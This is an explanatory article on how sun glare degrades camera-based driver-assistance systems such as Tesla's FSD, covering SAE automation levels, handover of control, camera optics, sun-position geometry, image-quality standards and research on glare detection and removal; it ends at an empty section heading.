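# Camera-Based Driver Assistance in Sun Glare and the Safe Return of Control to the Driver

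## What do these systems do, and who is driving when the sun blinds the camera?

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates a car while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Most of these systems rely on cameras to find the lane, traffic and signals ahead. Sun glare, meaning direct or reflected sunlight that hides part of the scene, can blind a camera much as it blinds a person. When the sun is low over the road, the lane markings or the car in front may disappear from the image. Safety then depends on whether the system detects that it has lost its view and whether the driver can take over in time.

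Most of the public evidence concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives using only cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust. Other makers' owner's manuals show that sun glare affects their cameras too.

### A drive into the sun

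Suppose a car is travelling along a highway at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, shortly before sunset. A camera-based system keeps it in its lane and maintains the gap to the car in front. The road bends west, bringing the sun just above the lane, and a white patch spreads over the car in front in the camera image. At first the driver gets no warning, and the car keeps its speed and follows a path based on whatever the image still contains. Then, if all goes well, the software detects that the view is too poor, displays a message and sounds a chime. The driver looks up, works out what the message means, takes the wheel and perhaps brakes. The system stops steering, and she alone now controls the car. If she took two seconds to respond, the car has travelled 56 metres since the chime, and further since the camera lost the car in front.

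Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor who has become one of the company's critics, had a similar experience. He posted a photograph from inside his car as it drove straight towards the sun on a recent version of FSD. The screen displayed "Take Over Immediately" and gave a blocked or blinded front camera as the reason. He wrote that the alert came within two minutes of driving into the sun. Futurism reported that Tesla enthusiasts replied that his windscreen was dirty. They may have been right, though dirt and sun can also act together. One photograph from a known critic is good evidence of what the alert looks like, but not of how often it appears.

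In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how long the system takes at each stage after an obstruction first comes into view: recognising it, deciding whether to stay engaged, alerting the driver and finally disengaging. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers by itself before the system disengages. The alert comes late in this sequence, and a driver who relies on it knows nothing of the earlier stages until it arrives. Slow recognition therefore leaves her less road in which to react.

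### From the camera to the brakes

SAE International, an association of engineers, maintains the vocabulary that regulators and carmakers use for these systems. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which SAE published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, defines the moment-to-moment work of driving as the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and responding to events, but not choosing a destination.

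A camera-based system does its share of the driving in stages. Software finds lanes, vehicles, people and signals in the camera's images. A planning stage then sets a path and a speed, and the car's controls turn that plan into steering and braking. FSD works this way. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the report that closed the first phase of the agency's investigation, describes a system that projects a path forward from traffic controls, vehicles, pedestrians and the roadway, which it detects using only cameras.

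Glare impairs the camera's view, and the later stages of the system have no independent way to make up for what it misses. If the software does not detect the car in front, the planner has no reason to slow down for it, so the brakes are not applied even though they work. The driver also cannot count on the car to slow down in poor visibility, as a cautious person would. Tesla states in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a page of its owner's manual, that its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control does not adapt speed to road and driving conditions. The warning for FSD is softer. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says the system "may operate at speed that may not be appropriate" in rain, fog and similar conditions, and lists direct sun among the things that can significantly degrade performance.

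### Who is driving, in SAE's terms

SAE's vocabulary for driving automation, *J3016* (2021), defines six levels according to which parts of the driving task the system performs and which remain with the human. Two of these levels matter for glare.

At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed on a sustained basis, while the driver "completes the OEDR subtask and supervises the driving automation system". OEDR (object and event detection and response) means noticing hazards and dealing with them. A Level 2 system does some of this itself, but SAE treats its ability as limited and assigns the driver whatever it misses. Supervising means watching how the system performs and stepping in when it does something wrong, without waiting for an alert.

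At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task within its limits. The human is what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who does not have to supervise but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene". SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. That kind of receptiveness is enough at Level 3 but not at Level 2.

The levels also differ in what happens after something goes wrong, as two of SAE's examples show. In one, a camera fault prevents a Level 1 steering feature from detecting lane markings. The feature displays a message and switches itself off at the same moment, and the driver, who has the same supervising role as at Level 2, must resume steering immediately. In the other, a radar fails on a Level 3 system, which requests intervention and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, so that the user can take over in an orderly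 way. The definitions require those seconds only at Level 3, though a Level 2 maker may choose to provide them. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning".

According to SAE, the human is driving a Level 2 system when the sun blinds the camera. SAE writes in its public chart, reprinted in SAE Update (2022), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". This applies even with feet off the pedals and hands off the steering. The rule covers FSD because Tesla labels it a partial driving automation system, SAE's name for Level 2. The woman in the imagined drive was therefore the driver throughout, including the seconds before the chime when she had no idea that anything was wrong.

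SAE's answer is limited because it assigns roles by how a feature is designed, not by how the driver behaves. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver. SAE also calls its levels technical rather than legal, so they do not settle who pays after a crash. The manufacturer determines the level of its own feature, and nobody can establish that level by testing the car, because it depends on what the manufacturer expects of the human as well as what the system can do.

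### Who enforces the limits

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which SAE defines as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features is designed to function. The conditions can include road type, weather, place and time of day. A maker could include low sun in a system's domain or leave it out.

SAE's automation levels differ in who enforces a system's operating limits. SAE expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor their own limits, to refuse to engage outside them and, at Level 3, to ask the user to take over in good time when a limit approaches. It doesn't expect this of Level 2 systems, which the driver decides when to switch on or off. A Level 2 system may therefore keep steering in direct sunlight, even if its maker has identified that as a problem, without breaking any SAE rule. Tesla's manual pages describe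 direct sunlight as a source of interference and leave the judgement to the driver.

Even a system that enforces its limits needs a rule for how long a loss of view may last. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the feature relies on a map, other sensors or the vehicle ahead, but it requests intervention if the lines stay hidden for longer. Sun glare would call for a similar distinction between brief flickers through trees and lasting glare on a long straight road.

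### A warning is not a disengagement

People often use "the system gave up" for several different events. They leave the car in different hands.

| Event | What happens | Who controls steering and speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message or sound alerts the driver to a poor view | The system, under the driver's supervision |
| Reduced function | One feature switches off or works less well while others continue | The system for what remains, the driver for the rest |
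| Disengagement by the system | The system stops controlling the car | The driver, ready or not |
| Takeover by the driver | The driver steers or brakes and ends the system's control | The driver |
| Silent failure | The camera has lost part of the scene and the system has not detected it | The system, working from a faulty picture of the road |

FSD can keep driving while a warning appears and clears. *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, an article on the owners' news site Not Tesla App, describes how Tesla redesigned these messages after drivers complained that repeated alerts distracted them, especially in bad weather. Frequent warnings catch more of the moments that matter, but a driver who has seen many harmless ones may give the next one less attention.

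Reduced function is easier to miss because the car still seems to be working normally. According to Nissan's X-Trail e-POWER manual, direct sunlight can impair the camera's visibility and make emergency braking for pedestrians unavailable. The function returns automatically when the condition passes. Until then, a driver who overlooks the message won't know that this safeguard is missing, at a time when pedestrians are already hard to see. Sunlight can also disable a camera by heating it. For the 2025 Leaf, Nissan says that direct sun and a hot cabin can overheat the camera, which disables Steering Assist until the interior cools.

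Tesla goes further for its simpler features, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer (lane steering). *Troubleshooting Alerts* describes an alert that appears when a front camera lacks adequate visibility, which bright sunlight can cause. Both features are unavailable while the condition lasts. If they are already running when visibility becomes inadequate, the driver has to be ready for them to stop. Tesla warns separately that the cruise control can cancel unexpectedly at any time.

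Researchers working with a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that drivers initiated the vast majority of transfers of control from Level 2 systems, according to the article in SAE Update. They read this as a sign that people can recognise situations the systems handle badly. The finding is encouraging, but it covers driving in general, not sun glare specifically. Drivers must also notice a problem to take over in time, and a count of successful takeovers leaves out the occasions when they didn't.

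Those occasions make silent failure the most dangerous of the five. According to Tesla's manual, the car displays a message when a camera is "obstructed or blinded", but the software can do this only after detecting the condition. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, FSD either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It had also lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected one. In its July letter, the agency adds that the drivers may not have known that the system was in trouble or that they had to act. These findings, from an open investigation of nine crashes, establish that silent failure happens but not how often.

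### What makers fit

Tesla began to move from cameras with radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Newer software also switched off the radar in older cars, Nedelea (2024) reported in *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving*. At that time he counted Tesla as the only carmaker to have given up on radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), while the rest of the industry combined cameras with radar and sometimes with lidar. Subaru built its EyeSight system around two forward cameras so that the software can work out distance from the difference between their images, but both cameras face the sun when the car drives towards it.

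Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends using only cameras by arguing that people drive with vision and intelligence, so cars should be able to as well. Nedelea accepts the logic but objects that cameras do not perceive depth as human eyes do, and that a car with only cameras has no other source of information when the image fails. The second objection matters more for glare. Radar sends out its own radio waves and does not need daylight, so it can still measure the distance to a car that is no longer visible in a washed-out image.

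Radar cannot read a painted line or the colour of a traffic light, so a car with radar may keep its distance in glare and still lose track of its lane. The Leaf's assistance systems share a camera and a radar, but Steering Assist still stops working when the camera overheats. Extra sensors therefore reduce the problem but do not remove the need for somebody to take over.

### The backup looks into the same sun

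At Level 2, the driver is the backup when glare blinds the camera. A backup protects best when it fails for different reasons than the device it backs up. The central difficulty is that the sun that washes out the camera image can also dazzle the driver through the windscreen, just when she has to find the lane and the car ahead without help.

The driver's view differs from the camera's. She can lower the visor, put on sunglasses or move her head, while the camera behind the windscreen stays where it is. Glare in her eyes is a cue that the camera may also be impaired, which she would not get from a software fault, for example. But her view is an unreliable guide to the camera's. With the visor down, she may see the road well enough and have no reason to suspect that the system can no longer detect it. If the system also gives no warning, she has to infer the danger from the way the car moves,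 and a car that has failed to detect an obstacle may keep going straight and steadily until it reaches it.

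## What does a low sun do to a camera image?

A low sun damages a camera image in two ways. The more obvious is a white patch, like the one that hid the car in front in the imagined drive, where the light is too strong for the pixels to record any detail. Stray sunlight also makes the whole image paler, so a dark car on a grey road can become very faint even if no pixel has reached its limit. Better sensors reduce the first kind of damage much more than the second.

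### Exposure and saturation

A pixel collects light during a short exposure and converts the total into a number, up to a maximum. At that maximum the pixel is saturated, and more light does not change the number. If a white van and the bright sky behind it both saturate their pixels, they look identical, and no later processing can find the edge between them in that frame.

A shorter exposure saturates fewer pixels, but it also makes the shadows darker and noisier. Headlights at night pose the same problem as the sun on a smaller scale. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) shows the trade-off in phone photographs of night traffic, taken at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist and a motorcyclist near oncoming headlights became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, until the glare spread over much of both at the longest setting.

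Dynamic range describes how wide a span of brightness a camera can record in one image. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

dynamic range = 20·log10(Lmax/Lmin)

Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest luminance the camera can record. Luminance is the light that a surface sends towards the viewer, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Every 20 dB is a factor of ten, so 120 dB means a ratio of a million to one. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021), a review of car cameras, gives tunnel entrances and a low sun as obvious examples of scenes with a wide range of luminance.

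The width of that range depends mostly on whether the sun is in view. *Traffic-compensated luminance measurement* (2016), an SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden study of light at a road tunnel, puts the solar disc at probably 100 million to 1,000 million cd/m². On the horizon, the disc dims to roughly 600,000 cd/m² because its light passes through much more air. The table compares these values with the rest of a road scene. The asphalt and pedestrian figures are illustrative estimates, which assume that asphalt reflects 12% of 25,000 lux and dark clothes reflect 5% of 3,000 lux.

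| Part of the scene | Luminance (cd/m²) | Ratio to the shaded pedestrian | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar disc, well above the horizon | 100 million to 1,000 million | 2 million to 20 million | 126 to 146 |
| Solar disc on the horizon | 600,000 | 12,000 | 82 |
| Typical scene in full sun | 5,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Daytime sky, as Liu and colleagues model it | 3,000 | 60 | 36 |
| Asphalt under a low sun | 1,000 | 20 | 26 |
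| Pedestrian in dark clothes, in shade | 50 | 1 | 0 |

A 120 dB camera can therefore record the road and the pedestrian together with plenty of dynamic range to spare. It cannot also record the sun's disc once the sun is clear of the horizon, but that alone would matter little because the disc is only about half a degree wide. On a camera with 1,936 pixels across an 85-degree view, the disc is about 11 pixels wide and covers some 100 pixels out of two million. It could hide a distant traffic light, or a car 200 metres away, which looks about as wide as the disc. Sunlight can hide anything nearer only if it spreads beyond the disc in the image.

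### Flare and the windscreen

A perfect camera would focus a point of light onto a single pixel, but in a real one some of the light scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body and lands on other pixels. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a glare spread function, which gives the amount of stray light at each distance from the bright point. The function has a sharp peak at the centre and a tail so long that a bright pixel in one corner of the image can affect the opposite corner. They add that vehicle cameras, which have to be small and cheap, typically use simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings.

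Lens flare is the visible part of this stray light. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Scattering flare arises at the edge of the aperture and at dust and scratches, and can draw streaks across the image. Reflective flare comes from light reflecting between lens surfaces. A modern coated surface reflects less than 1% of the light, and reflective flare has been reflected at least twice before it reaches the sensor, so any pair of surfaces contributes less than about one ten-thousandth of the original light. For a source of 100 million cd/m², that limit is 10,000 cd/m², ten times the luminance of the asphalt in the table. The reflections are usually out of focus, which spreads and dims them, but a lens has many pairs of surfaces that can produce them.

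Veiling glare is stray light that covers the image more evenly. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to scattering at imperfect surfaces and coatings. In the optical systems tested for *LensBridge* (2026), a paper on correcting such images, it mainly caused gradual changes in brightness across the image and affected fine patterns less. It looks like mist, and a single frame doesn't clearly show that it comes from the camera.

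The windscreen also scatters sunlight into the camera, because of dust, fine scratches and the greasy film that builds up inside the glass. The camera sits close to the glass and focuses far beyond it, so a smear appears as haze instead of a recognisable spot. The inside of the glass can also reflect the dashboard into the image. In *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) rate the effect of different conditions on each type of sensor from 0 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Cameras score 5 for both strong light and contamination, while radar scores 0 and 2.

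The two causes also multiply each other. A film that doubles the scattered share of the light doubles the veil, but the driver may not notice the film until she turns towards the sun. Ross Gerber's alert may have come from this combination.

Even a clean windscreen changes the camera image. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) compared photographs of a test pattern taken with and without a windscreen, measuring how much contrast remained in fine detail. The windscreen reduced the figure from 52% to 39% at some edges and raised it from about 46% to 53% at others, because the glass acts as a weak extra lens and shifts the focus. This effect on sharpness is separate from glare, but it means that a camera tested without the windscreen can perform differently in the car.

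### How a veil hides a car

The harm from veiling glare follows from a short formula. Let Lt be the luminance of an object, Lb that of the road behind it, and Lv that of the veil. The contrast in the image is

contrast = |Lt − Lb| / (Lb + Lv)

Contrast here is the difference in luminance between the object and the road, divided by the luminance of the road. The veil adds the same light to both, which leaves the difference unchanged but increases the divisor. In an illustrative case, a dark car at 700 cd/m² on a road at 1,000 cd/m² has a contrast of 300/1,000, or 0.30, without a veil. A veil of 4,000 cd/m² reduces this to 300/5,000, or 0.06, so the car is still in the image but at a fifth of its former contrast.

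Objects in shade lose more contrast. If the car and the road were both ten times darker, at 70 and 100 cd/m², the contrast without a veil would still be 0.30, but the same veil of 4,000 cd/m² would reduce it to 30/4,100, or less than 0.01. A pedestrian in the shadow of a lorry may therefore be almost invisible to the camera while a sunlit car nearby remains detectable.

A veil of 4,000 cd/m² represents a bad case. At the tunnel entrance it studied, SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden recorded peak veils of 427 to 520 cd/m² on six autumn days with the sun in direct view. Its camera saturated at 225,000 cd/m², so the institute says the true values could be two or three times higher. The car in the example would have a contrast of 0.20 under a veil of 500 cd/m² and 0.12 under one of 1,500 cd/m². The veil figures come from a formula for scattering in the human eye and leave out the windscreen,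 so they show the likely scale of the problem but not how bad it gets for a camera behind old glass.

The institute also found that the veil was stronger in the middle of the day, but in the morning and evening it was largest relative to the light in the tunnel opening. It suspects that the tunnel's slatted roof was part of the reason. Under the formula, a weaker veil can do more harm than a stronger one if the road is darker, which may be a more general reason.

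### Wet roads, tunnels and tree shadows

A wet road can reflect a low sun into the camera. A smooth film of water reflects about 2% of the light from a high sun, but about a third when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon. The reflection comes from below, where a hood or visor does not block it, and it lies across the lane markings.

Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured how much contrast road markings lose under such conditions. They drove a car through simulated rain and glare from a lamp on an Austrian test track and analysed frames from the video that the driver-assistance software used. They calculated contrast as the difference in brightness between marking and road, divided by the sum of the two. By day, the contrast of flat painted lines fell from 0.25 on the dry road to 0.06 in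 the rain. With a wet road and the lamp shining at dusk or at night, contrast was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on the type of marking. The lamp made little difference on a dry road at dusk.

The rain result is much more certain than the glare result. The glare came from a lamp instead of the sun, and the lamp's position affected the measurements so strongly that Certad and colleagues call their glare findings inconclusive. Two of the four researchers worked in the road-marking industry, which stands to gain from their recommendation of structured markings but less obviously from the contrast figures.

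Changes in light cause a different problem, because a camera sets its exposure from the frames it has just taken. In a tunnel it settles on a long exposure, which is far too long at the exit, so the road ahead appears white until the camera adjusts. The delay differs between cameras, but if it were half a second, for example, a car at 100 km/h would travel 14 metres before the camera adjusted. Tree shadows can be worse. With a shadow every 10 metres, the light at that speed changes from bright to dark and back nearly three times a second, so a camera with the same delay would have the wrong exposure much of the time. Zhang and colleagues add that sunlight reflected off glossy surfaces makes it hard to choose an exposure.

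### What high-dynamic-range sensors can fix

High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras combine several measurements of the same scene. One method takes a short exposure for the bright areas and a long one for the dark areas, then merges them. According to *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026), a paper on sensor design, this works very well for static scenes but fails to capture motion. If the two exposures are 10 milliseconds apart, a car at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres between them, and the merged image may show nearby objects doubled or smeared. Different exposure times also produce different amounts of noise, according to *Real-time Tone Mapping* (2020), a review of HDR imaging. The noise can therefore change abruptly where the merged image switches from one exposure to the other.

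Other sensors avoid the delay by placing a large and a small light detector in every pixel. Liu and colleagues simulated one such design from the sensor maker Omnivision. The small detector is 100 times less sensitive than the large one, which can extend the dynamic range by up to 40 dB at the bright end. The sensor reads the large detector twice, at high and low gain, and the small one once, so a single shot yields three images.

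In a simulated tunnel, the large detector saturated at the bright opening, while the combined image kept its contrast throughout. In a night scene with headlight flare, the combined image showed a motorcyclist more clearly and kept a deer visible in the dark. Both scenes were static simulations, so they provide little evidence about a moving car with the sun in view. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that HDR cameras largely solve the problem, at least for tunnel entrances and exits.

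Even these sensors can saturate when the sun is in the frame, and they don't remove the veil. In the worked example, the veil raised the car's luminance to 4,700 cd/m² and the road's to 5,000 cd/m². A 120 dB sensor easily records both values, but the contrast between them is still only 0.06. Software can subtract an estimate of the veil and stretch the remaining contrast, but the random noise from the extra light remains.

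### When and where the sun is in the way

The sun's height above the horizon, h, depends on the latitude φ, the season and the time of day:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

The declination δ varies with the season, from zero at the equinoxes to about 23.4 degrees north or south at the solstices. The hour angle H is the time before or after solar noon, expressed as an angle at 15 degrees per hour.

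At an equinox the first term is zero, so sin h = cos φ cos H. At latitude 40 degrees, roughly that of Madrid or Philadelphia, the sun rises at H = 90 degrees and reaches a height of 15 degrees at H = 70.2 degrees. This difference of 19.8 degrees means the sun stays below 15 degrees for about 79 minutes after sunrise and again before sunset. The period is about 103 minutes at the winter solstice and 86 minutes at the summer solstice. It is longer farther north, for example about 107 minutes at latitude 55 degrees on an equinox.

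A low sun matters only if the car is driving towards it and nothing blocks it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare*, applied these conditions to Cambridge, Massachusetts. They counted glare when the car had a clear line to the sun and the sun was within 25 degrees of the car's heading horizontally and within 25 degrees of the road's slope vertically. A sun 28 degrees high therefore meets the vertical condition on a road that climbs at 4 degrees, but not on a level road.

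The times when glare is possible vary widely with a car's heading and the season. On 20 June, glare in Cambridge was possible around 6 and 7 a.m. for cars heading roughly north-east to east, and from 6 to 8 p.m. for cars heading roughly west to north-west. On 20 December, the sun stayed low enough to expose some street direction to glare at every full hour from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m.

To account for buildings and trees, Li and colleagues downloaded Google Street View panoramas for points every 40 metres along the streets. They used a neural network to label each pixel as sky or obstruction, then traced the sun's path across each panorama and counted glare only where the sun fell on sky. Obstructions greatly reduced both the number of exposed streets and the duration of glare. At one site, the method predicted that the sun would disappear at 6:45 pm, and photographs showed it gone at 6:46. At seven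 other sites, the error was also under three minutes.

Those checks confirm when the sun disappears, but not whether anyone was dazzled. The method also treats trees as solid walls, although real leaves let some sunlight flicker through. Only about 400 sites had images from the months when trees are bare, too few for a map of winter, when the sun stays low for longest.

A car could do much of this calculation. Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, describe earlier work that used GPS position, heading and road slope to help find the sun in the camera image. A map and a clock are therefore enough to predict much direct glare before the car sets off, which is unusual for a road hazard. Clouds, parked lorries and reflections from wet roads are harder to predict. Glare does not always require a low sun. The abstract of *Sun Position and Twilight Times for Driver Visibility Assessment*,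 an SAE paper, notes that the sun can dazzle at almost any hour if it lines up with the object that matters, such as an overhead traffic light.

### The eye and the camera

The 25-degree limit comes from research on human drivers, and a camera may need a different one. The eye also scatters light, so a person looking into the sun sees a veil of light too. But different parts of the retina adapt separately, while an ordinary camera uses one exposure for the whole frame. Esfahani and Wang observe that drivers also slow down and look away from the brightest part of the scene, whereas a fixed camera cannot turn away.

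Esfahani and Wang point out that shutter speed and exposure strongly affect how glare looks in an image. These settings differ between cameras, so a phone photograph taken through the windscreen is weak evidence of what the car's own camera recorded at that moment.

### What the image-quality standard measures

Carmakers and suppliers long had no consistent way to compare cameras on these points. In March 2025, the engineers' association IEEE published its *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality*, known as IEEE 2020 (IEEE, 2025). *IEEE 2020*, a page by Imatest, a test-software company that helped write the standard, lists seven measures, including flare, dynamic range and noise. A flare test measures how much light from a bright source reaches parts of the image that should be dark. The IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* page describes the standard's purpose as specifying measurement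 methods and metrics, and mentions no minimum score.

The standard's measure of dynamic range accounts for stray light. The usual method finds the darkest patch whose signal still equals its noise. *IEEE 2020*, an article by the test equipment maker Image Engineering, whose engineers also worked on the standard, explains that this method is flawed because stray light brightens dark patches and so improves their score. The IEEE 2020 standard instead compares the difference between two patches with their average noise, by default using patches with a brightness ratio of 2:1.

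Suppose two patches measure 10 and 20 units with a noise of 2. The signal-to-noise ratio of the darker patch and the contrast-to-noise ratio between the patches are both 5. If stray light adds 300 units to both patches and raises the noise to 6, the patches become harder to tell apart. The contrast-to-noise ratio falls to 1.7, but the signal-to-noise ratio of the darker patch rises to about 52.

Laboratory lamps cannot fully reproduce the sun. Image Engineering's sun simulator reaches 1 million cd/m², and a device from DXOMARK (2025), another equipment maker, reaches 1.5 million. Both are bright enough to simulate a sun on the horizon but fall far below the 100 million cd/m² or more of a sun that has risen clear of it. A lamp of 1 million cd/m² would have to look ten times as wide as this higher sun to send as much light into the lens, so it would cover much more of the image. The DXOMARK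 device also tests only the sensor and lens, so a camera can do well on it and still lose most of its contrast behind a scratched windscreen.

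## How much does glare reduce detection, and how much can be recovered?

Glare makes perception software miss vehicles, signs and lane lines. How much it misses depends on the task, the size of the object and whether the pixels have saturated. Image processing can restore contrast to a car that stray light has only made pale, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory scenes, simulators and streets at night, so it is a better guide to how detection fails than to how often it fails in a car driving towards a low sun.

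### Measured losses

Alam and colleagues tested five tasks on a laboratory scene of a tunnel with objects found on and around roads. They ran the same software on images of the scene with strong light sources and under even lighting, and treated its output under even lighting as the correct answer. The glare came from real light entering a lens, but not from sunlight.

| Task | Software | Measure | Score if glare changed nothing |
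|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | YOLOv5 | Overlap between detected boxes and reference boxes | 1 |
| Object recognition | Detic | Average precision across types of object | 1 |
| Tracking | DeepSORT | One minus the rate of errors | 1 |
| Lane detection | Spatial CNN | Error in the position of lane points | 0 |
| Depth estimation | MiDaS | Error in the map of distances | 0 |

Scores on the untreated images tended to worsen significantly at the longest exposures. Alam and colleagues used longer exposure to represent stronger glare, but a longer exposure brightens the car, the road and the veil in the same proportion, so their contrast hardly changes until pixels saturate. The decline is therefore mainly an effect of saturation. A low sun that adds a veil without changing the exposure could produce a different pattern.

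The object detection score also favours large objects, because it divides the area that both sets of boxes share by the total area they cover. If a lorry fills 40,000 pixels and a pedestrian 250, software that finds the lorry but loses the pedestrian still scores 0.994. If the software also misses the pedestrian under uniform lighting, the miss does not affect the score.

The tracking score counts missed objects, false detections and identity switches, where the software confuses one object with another. If 100 reference objects, counted over all frames, produce 30 misses, 5 false detections and 5 switches, the score is 0.60. A tracker uses past frames to predict where an object will go next, so it can keep following a car through a short gap in detection, but the prediction soon becomes unreliable. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the tracker assumes a constant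 speed, the predicted position is wrong by 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two.

The tunnel scene is a weak test of depth estimation because its objects vary little in distance. MiDaS estimates depth from a single image, and a veil of glare might mislead such software by making near objects look pale, as distant ones normally do. Glare also disturbs software that works out the car's movement by following fixed points from frame to frame. Esfahani and Wang cite work by Chahine and Pradalier that identified sun glare as a significant cause of failure outdoors. Bright artefacts produce false matches, and blank areas leave fewer points to follow.

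*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to place an altered stop sign in front of a car, with the sun straight ahead. It found the combined predictions of several detection networks too unreliable and inconsistent for safe driving. The test does not separate the effect of the sun from that of the altered sign. The simulator also placed the sun at minus 10 degrees, which outdoors would be below the horizon. The test does show that the two problems can occur together, as they would with a faded or dirty sign in glare.

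Glare can also hide lane lines. *CleanMAP* (2025) used a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, to judge how hard lane lines were to see in drivers' images used to update road maps. The model rated the lines' invisibility at 7 out of 10 in an image with bright sun and a truck blocking part of the view, compared with 6 in a dusk scene. An image with both glare and worn lines received a confidence score of 0.4, too low for a map update, while the dusk scene received 1.8. These are a model's ratings of single images and do not measure how many lines a driver-assistance system would lose. Unlike a moving car, a map service can also discard a bad image and wait for a better one.

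Older datasets addressed parts of the problem. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025), a paper on assuring perception in autonomous systems, cites GLARE, a dataset of traffic signs in sun glare, and a paper by Yogamani and others on detecting glare in cars' surround-view cameras. In 2021, Esfahani and Wang collected 200 images from the web and had people mark the glare by hand. On average, their best network found 76% of the glare pixels, but only 45% of the pixels it marked were glare. Their test measured how well software locates glare, not how many cars or signs the glare hides.

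### A method that estimates the missing brightness

Ordinary glare removal uses the brightness of the source to calculate how much stray light to subtract. When the source saturates its pixels, the recorded brightness is far too low. Alam and colleagues designed a method that estimates the true brightness from the stray light elsewhere in the image.

1. Before the cameras go into use, the researchers photograph a light behind a hole 2 millimetres wide. They combine several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image and fit a curve to the way the light spreads:

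   g(r) = p1·δ(r) + p2·exp(−p3·r^p4)

Here r is the distance from the source in pixels, δ is the sharp central peak, and the four values of p set the strength and shape of the peak and the tail. The researchers fit one curve to several cameras together, which helps it work on a camera without its own curve.

2. In each new image, the software separates saturated pixels from unsaturated ones.

3. It looks for pixels that should be almost black in at least one colour, such as those in the shadow under a car. Most of the light they record must be stray. The software blurs the image slightly first so that noise does not distort this reading.

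4. It calculates how bright the saturated area must have been to send that much stray light to the dark pixels. The calculation rules out negative brightness anywhere in the image.

5. It replaces the saturated values with this estimate.

6. It reverses the spreading of the light, a step called deconvolution. The Wiener filter that it uses for this limits the correction where noise would overwhelm the image.

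A simple example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a source fills one pixel, which can record at most 4,095, and a hundred-thousandth of the source's light reaches a dark pixel, which reads 40. The source's actual brightness must be about 4 million. Software that used the recorded 4,095 would subtract only 0.04 from the dark pixel, leaving nearly all the stray light in place.

Alam and colleagues also applied the method to night-time images from a GoPro camera on an experimental autonomous car. The table gives the number of detections in selected images after different kinds of processing.

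| Processing | Objects detected | Lane points detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 316 |
| Saturated-pixel-aware method | 17 | 388 |
| C2PNet, a haze-removal network | 16 | 313 |
| PFFNet, another haze-removal network | 14 | 193 |
| Wiener filter alone | 15 | 290 |
| Unsharp masking, which sharpens edges | 14 | 313 |
| Local Laplacian filter, which raises local contrast | 13 | 12 |

With the new method, the software detected one more bus and a street sign that it had missed, as well as 23% more lane points. Several alternatives did worse than no processing. The local Laplacian filter, which is meant to bring out detail, nearly eliminated the lane detections, so making an image look clearer to a person does not necessarily improve detection.

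These counts do not show how many detections were correct. After the local Laplacian filter, for example, the software reported three buses instead of one, and the extra two could be real buses that the glare had hidden or false detections. The average confidence rose from 60.5% to 70.7% with the new method, but about six of those ten percentage points came from a single new street sign. The sign was detected at 37.5% confidence, which raised the average because a type of object with no detections counts as zero.

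On the wider set of night-time images, the method beat the best alternative by 5.15% in object detection, 18.16% in object recognition and 1.03% in lane detection. These figures compare one treatment with another, so they do not measure how much of the original loss the method recovered. Alam and colleagues note that this set was small and contained few cases of glare. The gain in lane detection is too small to suggest that processing solves that problem.

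The method also needs enough dark areas in the image to estimate the stray light, and a bright, snow-covered road may have few. In the tunnel scene, it performed poorly on object detection at short exposures and lost performance at very long ones, so a car's software would have to apply it selectively. The calibration covers the lens and camera body, but a greasy film on the windscreen spreads light differently and can change from one week to the next.

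### Why contrast can return but saturated detail cannot

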